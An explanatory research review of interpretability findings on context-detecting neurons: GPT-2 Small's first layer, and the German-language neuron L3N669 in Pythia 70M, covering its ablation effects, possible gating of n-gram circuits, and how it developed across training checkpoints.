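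The context names are less reliable than the contributions. Gibson gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 the 50 highest-ranking tokens for each neuron and asked it to name a topic and leave out neurons with too many odd tokens. Most names fit well, but DeepSeek-R1 labeled neuron 1382 "Medical Symptoms and Conditions" even though its top tokens include "showing", "famous" and "surprising". Gibson also left out several neurons whose tokens reflected social stereotypes, so the published list is not a representative sample of what the first layer detects.

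The tokens with the highest contributions can be misleading even when they look coherent. For example, neuron 1621 seems to respond to military history, but the earlier post suggests that it may combine a feature for war with the opposite of a feature for the twenty-first century. Its extreme tokens would then reveal little about the many tokens in between, which also affect the sum.

### How accurate the approximation is

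To test the approximation, Gibson put "the" at the current position, ran the model, and calculated what the six heads actually contributed to each neuron's input. On 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, the median correlation between the approximate and true contributions was 0.9485. The approximation left a median of 14.26 percent of the variance in the true contributions unexplained.

A correlation of 0.9485 means that about 10 percent of the variance would remain unexplained even if the predictions had the best possible scale and offset. The remaining 4 percentage points or so probably come from predictions that are consistently too high, too low or wrongly scaled, although the comparison is rough because both figures are medians. This agrees with Gibson's observation that some neurons show a small systematic bias, which the paper does not explain.

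These figures are much more informative than the total variation distance of 0.05, because misplacing 5 percent of the attention could in principle change the input a lot. In the invented example, moving that 5 percent from "program" to "colour" would change the input by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, more than the total in passage A. Such a one-sided error is unlikely when the evidence comes from many tokens, and the high correlation suggests that it is rare.

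The errors are easier to understand for texts with an unusual share of stop words. On the Bible, the approximation consistently underestimated the contribution to the religious neuron, 1710, because it uses denominators from an ordinary text. For example, if a head's true denominator on the Bible were 0.8 and the calibration value were 1, the approximation would give only 80 percent of the head's true contribution. The predictions would be too small by about the same proportion throughout the text, so they would still rise and fall in the right places.

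According to the earlier post, the Bible's short verses and many line breaks lower the denominator of head 6 and raise that of head 8, so the approximation should underestimate head 6 and overestimate head 8. Since the total came out too low, the underestimates presumably outweighed the overestimates. A calibration text closer to the material would reduce these errors. Gibson suggests using a programming text to study code, or sorting texts into groups with similar denominators.

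Using "the" throughout is a more serious restriction. The true values in the test also had "the" at the current position, so the correlation doesn't show how well one set of contributions would work for other current tokens. According to the earlier post, this is probably the main source of error in predicting a neuron's real input on unaltered text. For neuron 1710, the post's predictions were off by about 0.5 in either direction at individual positions, but they mostly agreed with the model on whether the neuron would fire.

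### Why Pythia's first layer cannot do the same

Gibson studied one small model in detail, and only its first layer. In later layers, the residual stream at each position already contains information from other positions, so a fixed contribution per token is no longer enough. Many second-layer heads in GPT-2 Small seem to have almost purely positional attention. The earlier post suggests that these heads could average the first layer's results again to reduce noise, but it does not test this. Gibson also did not ablate any of the neurons, so the work explains how they detect a context, but not whether the model needs them or whether they gate later computation.

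The first feed-forward layer of a Pythia model cannot detect context in this way, because it runs in parallel with attention. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, then, leaving out the rescaling, the two designs are:

- GPT-2: y = x + attention(x), then output = y + MLP(y)
- Pythia: output = x + attention(x) + MLP(x)

In GPT-2, the feed-forward layer reads y, which already includes the output of the six heads. In Pythia, it reads x, which in the first layer is only the vector for the current token. A first-layer neuron in Pythia therefore has the same activation on "return" in Go as in C. Only neurons from Pythia's second layer onward can respond to the surrounding text.

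The parallel design is meant to speed up training. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an earlier model with the same design, reports that the design made training about 15 percent faster in another project, with similar loss early in training. *Pythia* (2023) adopted it for the same reason.

Later layers in Pythia could still average over many tokens, but separating position from content is harder there. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate part of each query and key by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. Which of two tokens a head attends to more can therefore depend on their positions. For example, a head might attend more to one token at even positions and more to the other at odd positions, and then no single kernel would describe it. After a preliminary look at Pythia, Gibson could not rule out this kind of behaviour.

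But some parts of the rotation are so slow that position hardly matters over a short distance. According to the earlier post, a head that relies mainly on these parts could summarise the context much as the six heads in GPT-2 Small do. Heads like this in earlier layers could supply the evidence for the German neuron in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, but Gibson's analysis does not cover this.

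## What the German neuron in Pythia 70M does to later layers

Quirke and colleagues used a software library that numbers layers from zero, so the six layers of Pythia 70M run from 0 to 5. The German neuron, L3N669, is neuron 669 in layer 3. Attention in layer 3 runs in parallel with the neuron, so only layers 4 and 5 can read what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Any later computation that the neuron gates must therefore take place in one of these two layers.

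### Finding the neuron

Quirke and colleagues took German and English text from the European Parliament part of The Pile, with validation sets of 2,000 examples. For each neuron in the model, they collected 10,000 activation values on German and 10,000 on English. They then fitted a one-neuron logistic regression probe to 16,000 of these values, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 4,000.

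L3N669 had the highest F1 score, 0.97. If its precision and recall were both 0.97, the probe would miss about 60 of the roughly 2,000 German test values and wrongly flag about 60 English ones. F1 ignores the English values that correctly stay below the threshold, so the researchers also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which includes them, and got similar results.

If the activations came from the validation sets, many of them must share a text, so a random split would put values from the same text into both the training and test data. That could inflate a large classifier's score, but a single threshold can memorise very little. A bigger limitation is that the researchers compared German only with English, so the score doesn't show that L3N669 is specific to German.

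High accuracy is also weak evidence that the model uses a neuron. The researchers separately ablated 229 neurons whose F1 score exceeded 0.85 at some point in training, and most of these ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. But fixing L3N669 at its average activation on English text raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by more than 10 percent.

The comparison with the other neurons shows that ablating the German neuron does more harm than ablating just any neuron would. The comparison is less demanding than it seems, though, because most of the 229 neurons no longer separated German from English well by the end of training. Fixing the neuron at its English average is also a poor test of its effect on English text, where its activation is already close to that value.

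### Separating the direct effect from the indirect effect

Ablating L3N669 changes what the neuron writes to the residual stream, which in turn changes what layers 4 and 5 compute. Quirke and colleagues separated these two changes with a method from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models react to ablation. The method combines parts of two runs on the same text.

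To measure the neuron's direct effect, the researchers first ran the model normally and stored the activations of all later components. They then ran it again with the neuron fixed at its average activation on English text and the later activations replaced with the stored ones, so that only the neuron's own output differed between the two runs.

To measure the indirect effect, they stored the activations of layers 4 and 5 from a run in which the neuron was fixed at its English average. They then inserted those activations into a second run in which the neuron was left free, so the neuron's own output was normal but layers 4 and 5 behaved as if it were still fixed.

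In symbols, let a be the neuron's usual activation, ā its English average and w its write weights. Let g(a) be everything that layers 4 and 5 add to the stream when the activation is a, and let r be the rest of the stream, which is the same in every run. The final stream is then:

| Run | Final stream | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | r + a × w + g(a) | none |
| Neuron's own write changed | r + ā × w + g(a) | direct |
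| Response of later layers changed | r + a × w + g(ā) | indirect |
| Full ablation | r + ā × w + g(ā) | total |

Subtracting the first row from the others shows that the direct and indirect changes add up exactly to the total change in the stream. The notation omits that g also depends on the neuron's activation at earlier tokens, because attention can carry its signal forward. McGrath and colleagues point out that a direct effect can occur only at the neuron's own token position.

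The effects on the loss do not add up in the same way. Suppose the correct token has a single competitor and leads it by 3 in the logits, with 1 coming from the neuron's own write and 2 from the later layers' response to it:

| Removed | Remaining lead | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 0.05 | none |
| direct contribution | 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| indirect contribution | 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
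| both | 0 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The two separate rises add up to only 0.34, about half of the total, even though the contributions are additive in the logits. The rises therefore can't be used to split the total into meaningful percentages.

On German text in general, Quirke and colleagues found that removing either the direct or the indirect effect of L3N669 caused a large increase in loss on average. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which produces an indirect effect with the opposite sign. In a model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than removing its direct effect alone, because later layers partly compensated. Since removing L3N669's indirect effect made German predictions worse on average, compensation cannot be the main response of layers 4 and 5.

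### What the neuron writes to the output

To find out which tokens the direct effect favours, Quirke and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which takes the dot product w · u of the neuron's write weights w and a token's vocabulary vector u. If the product is positive, the neuron raises the token's logit when active.

They chose the 200 most frequent tokens in each language, leaving out any without a letter, such as numbers and punctuation. They then removed the 12 tokens that were on both lists and averaged the results over the remaining 188 in each language. The neuron strongly raised the average logit of the German tokens and had almost no effect on the English ones.

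The neuron still makes English tokens less likely, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If German tokens have half the total probability, adding 1 to every German logit raises their share to 0.73 and lowers the share of all other tokens to 0.27. If the German share is already 0.95, the same addition raises it only to 0.98. The direct effect is therefore most useful when the other components leave some doubt about the language of the next token, and it has little effect on the relative probabilities of different German tokens. A given activation raises each German logit by the same amount whatever words came before, so this part of the neuron's role involves no gating.

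An average over frequent tokens could hide exceptions, including English tokens that the neuron raises and others that it lowers. A more general problem is that later layers may remove what a component has written. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to one head in the first layer, and together they removed about 91 percent of that head's output.

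Direct logit attribution still assigned large effects to the first-layer head. For example, after a sentence saying that something was either on the top shelf of a cupboard or on the other one, it indicated that the head favoured "bottom" over "top". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text hardly changed its apparent contribution, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word.

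The same problem affects measurements of a neuron's direct effect. If layers 4 and 5 normally subtract part of the German neuron's output, the run that measures the direct effect removes that output but keeps the subtraction. German tokens then get lower logits than they would if both were removed, so the direct effect looks too large. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct logit attribution with interventions that also capture indirect effects, and Quirke and colleagues did both. Their full ablation raised the loss by more than 10 percent, so erasure can't cancel all of the neuron's influence, but it could still distort how much of that influence appears to be direct.

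A neuron's write weights also contain no information about when it is active. For example, *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small that promotes much the same vocabulary as a group of other neurons but is active in different contexts.

### The 189 trigrams

Recognising an n-gram requires information from more than one position. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, an attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron uses the information about both words to raise the logit of "Prize".

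A German word could work the same way. Suppose the vocabulary splits *Entwicklung*, the German for "development", into *Ent*, *wick* and *lung*. At *wick*, attention can supply the preceding *Ent*, and a later feed-forward layer can then promote *lung*. In a contextual trigram, that layer does so only if the German neuron is also active.

Quirke and colleagues looked for such trigrams at places in the text where ablating L3N669 greatly increased the loss through its indirect effect. They kept those that the intact model predicted well and for which the total increase in loss was large, with the indirect increase larger than the direct one.

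In running text, a good prediction might depend on the rest of the sentence instead of the trigram. To rule this out, the researchers drew 20 random tokens from the 100 most frequent German ones and put the trigram at the end. The random tokens have no grammar or topic that would help the model predict the ending, but they still indicate that the language is German. The researchers filtered the candidates again with these prompts, which left 189 trigrams.

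On this set, ablating the German neuron raised the fully trained model's loss by more than 100 percent, mainly through the neuron's indirect effect. Doubling the loss on a single prediction squares the probability of the correct token, so 0.7 would become 0.49. This is a large effect for one neuron, but the percentage isn't directly comparable with the 10 percent increase on German text in general, because the researchers chose trigrams that already had a low loss. Doubling a loss of 0.2 adds less than raising a loss of 3 by 10 percent.

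The percentages also don't show how much of the neuron's importance comes from contextual trigrams. If one German token in ten completed such a trigram, and ablation raised the loss on those tokens by 0.5, they would account for only 0.05 of the increase in average loss. The rest would have to come from the direct boost to German tokens or from other circuits. Quirke and colleagues are confident that predicting contextual n-grams is an important function of the neuron, but they don't know whether later layers use it for anything else.

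### How a threshold can act as a gate

A later neuron's ordinary threshold is enough to combine an n-gram with a context, as in a made-up unit in layer 5 with these inputs:

- The first part of a German trigram adds 2.0.
- The active German neuron adds 1.5.
- The bias is −3.0.

Either signal alone leaves the sum below zero, while both together bring it to 0.5. ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GeLU, which Pythia uses, multiplies the sum x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For x = 0.5, this probability is 0.691, so GeLU outputs 0.346. In the last column of the table, the two signals instead add 2.0 and 1.5 directly to the logit of the trigram's ending.

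| Trigram begun | German neuron active | Sum of inputs | ReLU output | GeLU output | Plain addition to a logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3.0 | 0 | −0.004 | 0 |
| yes | no | −1.0 | 0 | −0.159 | 2.0 |
| no | yes | −1.5 | 0 | −0.100 | 1.5 |
| yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 3.5 |

The interaction term measures how much the effect of one signal depends on the other:

interaction = both − trigram alone − context alone + neither

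With ReLU, the interaction is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. With GeLU, it is 0.346 + 0.159 + 0.100 − 0.004, or about 0.60. With plain addition, it is 3.5 − 2.0 − 1.5 + 0 = 0. It is also zero for the sums in the third column, before the nonlinearity is applied, so the gate comes entirely from the nonlinearity.

The start of the trigram still changes the unit's output when the German neuron is inactive, because GeLU returns small negative values for moderately negative sums. The start lowers the output by 0.155 in that case, compared with raising it by 0.446 when the neuron is active. If the unit's write weights promote the ending, the start of the trigram would make the ending slightly less likely in English text.

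The context signal has the same effect as a change in the bias. Without it, the trigram evidence must exceed 3.0 to activate a ReLU unit; with it, the threshold is 1.5. Evidence between these values activates the unit only in German. Evidence above 3.0 activates it in either case, but the output is larger with the context signal. For example, a trigram that contributes 4.0 produces an output of 1.0 without the German neuron and 2.5 with it. The same unit can therefore be a complete gate for some inputs and a partial one for others.

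The interaction term is symmetric, so it can't be used to tell which signal is the gate. In the ReLU example, the start of the trigram controls the German neuron's effect as much as the German neuron controls the effect of the start of the trigram. It seems natural to call the German neuron the gate because it is active throughout a passage, whereas the start of any one trigram appears only occasionally.

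### Whether the experiments demonstrate gating

In an earlier abstract, Quirke and colleagues wrote that the German neuron helps "unlock" contextual n-grams. The final version of the paper describes late neurons that are active only if the German neuron is. This claim concerns the activations of later neurons, but the published measurements are of losses, probe scores and direct contributions to logits. They show clearly that predictions of some trigrams depend on L3N669 through layers 4 and 5. They are weaker evidence about how those layers combine the two signals.

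The researchers kept only trigrams with a larger indirect than direct effect, which partly explains why the indirect effect is larger on average in the final set. They say that they cherry-picked n-grams for which the neuron matters and make no claim about all n-grams. The 189 examples are still good evidence that later layers depend on the neuron for some trigrams, especially since this dependence persists after random German tokens. Estimating how common it is would require measuring a random sample of German trigrams, including those the model predicts without the neuron.

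An indirect effect shows that later layers pass on the neuron's influence, but they could do this without any gate. Suppose one unit in layer 5 reads only the German neuron, L3N669, and adds 1.5 to the logits of many German word endings. A separate unit detects the start of the trigram and adds 2.0 to the logit of its ending. Ablating the German neuron removes the 1.5, which is an indirect effect because it passes through layer 5. But the second unit adds 2.0 whether or not the German neuron is active.

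Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using path patching to trace such connections. It changes a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. Researchers could use it to identify which part of layer 4 or 5 depends on the German signal. They would still have to vary the start of the trigram to tell whether that part combines the two signals or just passes one on.

Researchers could look for a clue by using the prompts from Quirke and colleagues to measure which tokens gain the probability that the correct ending loses. In the example without a gate, the extra unit raises many German endings equally, so removing its contribution leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The correct ending would lose probability only to tokens the unit doesn't promote, such as English ones. If the German neuron gates the trigram detector, the correct ending should also become less likely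 relative to other German endings. This test would not be conclusive, because an ungated unit might promote some endings more than others.

A stronger test is to start with both signals absent and add them. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, restoring one input in a corrupted run has an effect if the inputs simply add, but not if both are necessary. In the ReLU example, switching on only the German neuron leaves the gated unit at zero, whereas under plain addition it raises the logit by 1.5. For Pythia, researchers could set L3N669 to its average German activation on English text, with and without the start of a German trigram. Running the same two texts with the neuron at its normal English activation would complete the table's four rows.

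Removing both inputs also helps to distinguish a gate from plain addition. With a gate, removing the German signal reduces the ReLU output from 0.5 to zero, and removing the trigram as well makes no further difference. Under plain addition, the logit contribution falls from 3.5 to 2.0 and then to zero. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* reports this pattern in GPT-2 Small, where removing a second input did little additional damage at connections already classified as AND gates but much more at those classified as additive.

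The ablation is also harder to interpret because setting the neuron to its English average may give later layers a false signal. Li and Janson distinguish two forms of this spoofing. In one, the model treats the text as a different but familiar kind of text. In the other, the false signal conflicts with the others in a way that never occurred in training, and later activations may become incoherent. Both are possible here, because the other components still receive German words while the neuron has its English value. The model might then fail to complete a trigram because of the conflict, even if no threshold in layers 4 or 5 normally depends on the German signal.

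One remedy would be to test a range of values between the neuron's English and German averages. In the ReLU example with the trigram present, the output stays at zero until the context contributes 1.0, then rises steadily. Under plain addition, the logit rises from the start. A sharp bend would support gating by threshold, but a smooth curve wouldn't rule it out, because GeLU is smooth and many units could have different thresholds.

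Several units may well be involved. Quirke and colleagues note that the contextual n-grams are not aligned with single neurons, so no one neuron in layer 4 or 5 corresponds to a particular trigram. Imagine three ReLU units that receive the same 2.0 and 1.5 as before, with biases of −1.0, −2.5 and −3.0, and that all promote the trigram's ending equally:

| Signals present | Bias −1.0 | Bias −2.5 | Bias −3.0 | Total |
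|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trigram only | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| German neuron only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The trigram's total effect is 3.5 when the German neuron is active and 1.0 when it isn't. Together, the units form a partial gate, although one of them responds to either signal alone. Examined on its own, the third unit would look like a complete gate, while the first would show a much weaker dependence. The fairest test would therefore measure the combined contribution of layers 4 and 5 to the logit of the trigram's ending in all four conditions.

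Gating is still a plausible explanation of the trigram results. The predictions depend on the German neuron through layers whose nonlinear units can easily produce this dependence, and the dependence is strong even when the preceding text has no useful meaning. But the published experiments give stronger evidence that the model needs the neuron for these predictions than about how later layers use it.

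### Reduced interference as a possible benefit

If later layers do gate German n-grams, it isn't obvious why. Someone who reads *Ent* and *wick* can guess *lung* without being told that the text is German. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the gate reduces interference by stopping n-gram detectors that are in superposition from responding to unrelated text.

The made-up ReLU unit shows how a gate could help. If it had no input from the German neuron and a bias of −1.5, it would still output 0.5 for the real trigram, but it would also output 0.5 for an English phrase that contributed 2.0 through interference. In the gated version, the same phrase gives a sum of −1.0, so the unit outputs zero.

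The gate offers no such protection within German text. A German phrase that wrongly contributes 2.0 would activate the unit with or without the gate, because the German neuron is active on that phrase too. Protection limited to other languages could still be worthwhile, since most of The Pile is English and the model can then use the same neurons for English n-grams with less risk of confusion.

Quirke and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. They observed that the model's predictions of the trigrams did not improve as the dependence on the German neuron developed. This does not rule out a benefit, because if the gate prevents false responses, the improvement should appear on text where the trigrams are absent, especially English text, rather than in the loss on German trigrams.

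The connection may also have a simpler explanation. The German neuron is active whenever a German trigram appears in ordinary German text, so its activation is useful evidence for the trigram, and training could strengthen the connection even if interference were negligible. Some word fragments also occur in several languages and need different continuations in each, so the context shows which one is needed.

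Researchers could test the interference hypothesis by activating L3N669 on English text that contains no German fragments. If the gate normally blocks false responses, German trigram detectors should start to respond to unrelated English phrases, and the endings they promote should become more likely there. The test would have to exclude the neuron's direct boost to German tokens, for example by changing only the neuron's input to layers 4 and 5.

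## How the German neuron and its circuit formed during training

EleutherAI saved 154 copies of Pythia 70M during its training, called checkpoints, and Quirke and colleagues repeated their measurements on them. The model learned to detect German and to predict the 189 trigrams at about the same time, very early in training. For a long while afterwards, it could predict the trigrams almost as well without the German neuron, L3N669. These predictions came to depend on the neuron only later.

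### Which training steps the checkpoints stand for

Quirke and colleagues give checkpoint numbers instead of training steps. A step is one update of the model's weights, and each step used about 2.1 million tokens. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, the checkpoints are the untrained model at step 0, ten early ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. If checkpoint 0 is the untrained model, checkpoint 10 is step 512, and every later checkpoint n is step 1,000 × (n − 10). This gives the following timeline:

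| Checkpoint | Step | Share of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 512 | 0.4% | The model learns almost all of the trigrams and many German detectors |
| 13 | 3,000 | 2% | L3N669 has reached an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 3% | Most of the other German detectors have become much less accurate |
| 20 | 10,000 | 7% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 14% | L3N669 reaches an F1 score of 0.97; until about now, ablating it hardly affects the trigrams |
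| 100 | 90,000 | 63% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 100% | Ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

The step numbers are an inference from the checkpoint numbers. Counting checkpoints from one rather than zero would move each result back by one checkpoint, which changes little. The checkpoint numbers are unlikely to stand for thousands of steps, because the model learned most of its ability to predict English around checkpoint 10, and learning was well under way long before step 10,000. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found that simple statistics such as word frequency explained at least half of the variance in Pythia 70M's predictions from step 64 onwards.

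The uneven spacing of the checkpoints makes it harder to judge how sudden a change was. The model trains for 256 steps between checkpoints 9 and 10, as many as in all of its earlier training, so a change that looks like a jump there may have been fairly smooth from step to step.

The later changes also look less gradual on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of the step number has the same width. L3N669 took about two and a half doublings after checkpoint 10 to reach an F1 score of 0.9, and the effect of ablating it on German text grew from 0.4 to over 10 percent in about three doublings. The scale doesn't change the order of events, but it partly determines whether a change looks sudden or gradual.

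Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, checked for this problem in masked language models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The change they studied was abrupt whether they plotted it against the training step, the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting values, or the length of the path the weights had travelled. The same check on Pythia would give stronger evidence for the contrast between the early and late changes.

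### How the parts came to work together

At checkpoint 20, L3N669 already separated German from English well, but the model made little use of it. If the loss on German text were 3, a 0.4 percent increase would lower the probability of the correct token by only about 1 percent, while a 10 percent increase would lower it by 26 percent.

Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning a circuit assembled from parts that had already formed and worked separately. The German detector could improve predictions on its own by raising the logits of common German tokens, and the n-gram circuit could do so by raising the logit of the right ending.

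In their earlier workshop abstract, Quirke and colleagues called this a "hierarchical feature" and said the German neuron itself formed gradually. In the final paper, they say the model mostly learned the neuron in the rapid early phase. The measurements fit both descriptions. The neuron's F1 score reached 0.9 within about 2,500 steps of checkpoint 10 and took another 17,000 to reach 0.97. If precision and recall are equal, this later improvement cut the share of German tokens the neuron missed from 10 to 3 percent.

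The researchers chose trigrams that depended on the neuron, apparently in the fully trained model, so that dependence was likely to be weaker at earlier checkpoints. The result on German text in general is more convincing because they didn't select that text this way. Selection may still affect that result, though, because they focused on L3N669 for having the largest effect of all the candidates.

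The growth could also come from the neuron's signal getting larger, rather than from later layers learning to use an unchanged signal. An F1 score measures how cleanly a neuron separates two languages, whatever the size of its activations. A neuron that averages 3 on German and zero on English could have the same F1 score as one that averages 0.3 and zero, but with the same write weights, ablating it would change the residual stream ten times as much.

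The damage from ablating L3N669 could therefore have grown because its activations or write weights grew, because layers 4 and 5 became more sensitive to its output, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a signal in the neuron's write direction at each checkpoint, keeping the signal's size constant relative to the residual stream. If layers 4 and 5 respond more strongly at later checkpoints, they have become more sensitive.

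### Growing dependence without better predictions

The loss on the trigrams improved only marginally after the early phase, even as the predictions became more dependent on the German neuron. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct ending has a single competitor and leads it by 2 in the logits. At first, the whole lead comes from the trigram alone. Later, part of it appears only when the German neuron is active:

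| Stage | Lead from trigram alone | Further lead when German neuron is active | Normal loss | Loss after ablation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 2.0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0% |
| middle | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 59% |
| late | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 147% |

The normal loss stays at 0.13 because the total lead is always 2. Training has made half of that lead depend on the German neuron without improving the prediction.

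It is unclear why training would do this. The change may have reduced interference, as Quirke and colleagues suspect, or it may have had no benefit. Many combinations of weights predict the trigrams equally well, and updates that improve other predictions could move the model from one combination to another.

Grokking is a partial parallel. In grokking, a network that already performs almost perfectly on its training data later switches to a mechanism that also works on new data. The switch is hard to see in the training loss but obvious in the network's performance on new data. Any benefit of the German circuit could likewise fail to show up in the loss on the trigrams.

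### German neurons that soon disappeared

About 2 percent of the model's neurons, 229 in all, separated German from English well at some point in training. Most of them peaked around checkpoint 10, and their scores had fallen steeply by checkpoint 15 (step 5,000). Unlike most of the group, L3N669 kept improving.

Quirke and colleagues do not know why the model formed so many German detectors so early. One possible reason is that a model's early predictions mostly follow overall token frequencies, and few things change those frequencies as much as the language does. Many neurons might pick up this difference before they develop more specific roles. A crude feature, such as the number of words that the tokenizer splits into short pieces, could also be enough to tell German from English.

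Ablating most of these neurons one at a time had no noticeable effect, but this is weak evidence about whether the model used them during the short period when they detected German. The published losses are from every tenth checkpoint, and only checkpoint 10 falls within this period. The neurons could also have been redundant, so ablating all of them together at checkpoints 10 to 15 would be a better test.

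Neurons in image classifiers can have a similar history. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues studied class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to images of one class, such as dogs, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), fell quickly over the next few, and then returned to a baseline that differed by layer.

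Unlike the short-lived German neurons, the class-selective neurons mattered while they were common. Ablating single neurons did much more damage in this early phase than later. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that these neurons help the network start learning and that those in the trained network are left over from this phase. The comparison with German neurons is loose, because a classifier has to output an image's class, whereas a language model uses the language of a text only to help predict the next token.

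### The learning-rate warm-up

Around checkpoint 10, the model improved at predicting English, German and the trigrams, and the German detectors appeared at the same time. Such a broad change may have a common cause outside the individual circuits. Quirke and colleagues think Pythia's learning-rate warm-up could be part of the explanation.

The learning rate controls the size of each update to the weights. During a linear warm-up, it starts near zero and rises by the same amount at every step, so the sum of the rates over the first n steps is roughly proportional to n². If the warm-up lasts at least 512 steps, this sum is four times as large at step 512 (checkpoint 10) as at step 256 (checkpoint 9). Three quarters of the total through step 512 therefore falls between these two checkpoints, compared with half if the rate were constant. A model could appear to learn many things at once between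 these checkpoints because its weights had barely changed before then.

According to *Pythia*, the learning rate falls after the warm-up along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, and by checkpoint 100 it is below 40 percent of the peak. The smaller updates could make later changes look more gradual than they would at a constant rate.

The evidence on the warm-up is mixed. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two internal measures of Pythia 1.4B jumped between steps 256 and 512, which is the interval between checkpoints 9 and 10. A shared warm-up would explain why models of such different sizes change at the same time, but their shared training data could also explain it.

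Other results suggest that the warm-up is not the whole explanation. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally went through the early phases of learning sooner than smaller ones, although EleutherAI used the same warm-up setting for all of them and gave the larger models lower peak learning rates. Learning rates are not directly comparable between model sizes, but the schedule alone evidently does not determine the timing. The abrupt change that Chen and colleagues studied came well after their warm-up had ended, so a warm-up is not necessary for such a change.

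A direct test would be to retrain Pythia 70M with a shorter and a longer warm-up. If the early transition moved with the end of the warm-up, the schedule would probably be the cause. The test should take little compute, since EleutherAI reports 510 GPU-hours for the full training run, and the first 5,000 steps would take about 18 of them.

Saving more checkpoints would also show how quickly the German detectors appear and disappear. teys7007 saved more checkpoints for a larger Pythia model in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, because the released ones were too far apart to show a different change early in training.

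### Whether models learn n-grams in a general order

Quirke and colleagues studied a single training run of one small model, but the order in which models learn n-grams, at least, seems to be much more general. Michaelov and colleagues analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints from transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and from two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running memory through the text. They trained 18 of the models themselves, using six random seeds for each architecture and the same text in the same order across architectures.

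For tens of thousands of English words in context, they compared each model's log-probability with estimates based on counts in its training data. The simplest estimate used only the word's frequency, while the others also used the one to four words before it. In all three architectures, the correlation with the single-word estimate peaked first, then the correlation with the two-word estimate, and so on up to five words. As the models' predictions came to match the estimates from longer sequences, they matched those from shorter ones less closely, especially in larger models.

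The researchers also combined word frequency, five-word sequences and the word's similarity in meaning to its context in one regression. When the influence of word frequency peaked, the three together explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The influence of frequency then declined as that of five-word sequences grew, and eventually both changed more slowly.

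This order makes it plausible that the model learned to detect German partly by modelling the frequencies of single German tokens, as Quirke and colleagues propose. The model may at first have predicted the last token of each trigram using only the token immediately before it. If *lung* nearly always follows *wick*, for example, the model can predict it without *Ent*. The random German tokens before each trigram ruled out help from earlier text, but they did not rule out this possibility. Replacing the first token of each trigram at every checkpoint would show when the model began to use that token.

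The evidence for a general order has limits. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, and all the test words were English. The study also covers the models' predictions, not the circuits behind them, so the way L3N669 developed could still be specific to one model. Michaelov and colleagues used ten training runs of Pythia 70M with different random seeds, which could be searched for German neurons to check whether second-order circuits form regularly.

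### What the history means for the quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that models learn in discrete steps. In Quirke and colleagues' summary, many abilities appear in rapid transitions, and those that seem to improve gradually consist of smaller parts, each of which appears in its own transition.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* gives some theoretical support for learning in stages. It analyses a simplified transformer mathematically and considers solutions that use only part of the relevant n-gram, such as the last token. Near these solutions, the gradient that guides training almost vanishes, so a model could stay there for some time before it improves again. But the n-grams in this study are patterns that a model picks up from its prompt, so the result applies to memorised German word fragments only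 by analogy.

The early transition in Pythia 70M is consistent with rapid learning but is weak evidence for the quantization model. That model predicts separate transitions for separate parts, but many abilities improved together, and the warm-up may have caused or sharpened the change.

The gradual growth of the second-order circuit is also consistent with the quantization model, because many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve. If each of the 189 trigrams suddenly became dependent on the German neuron, about 15 of them every 10,000 steps after checkpoint 30, the average effect of ablation would rise in almost a straight line even though no single trigram changed gradually. Plotting each trigram separately would show whether this happened. Sharp rises at different times would fit the quantization model, while slow rises in most of the trigrams would count against it.

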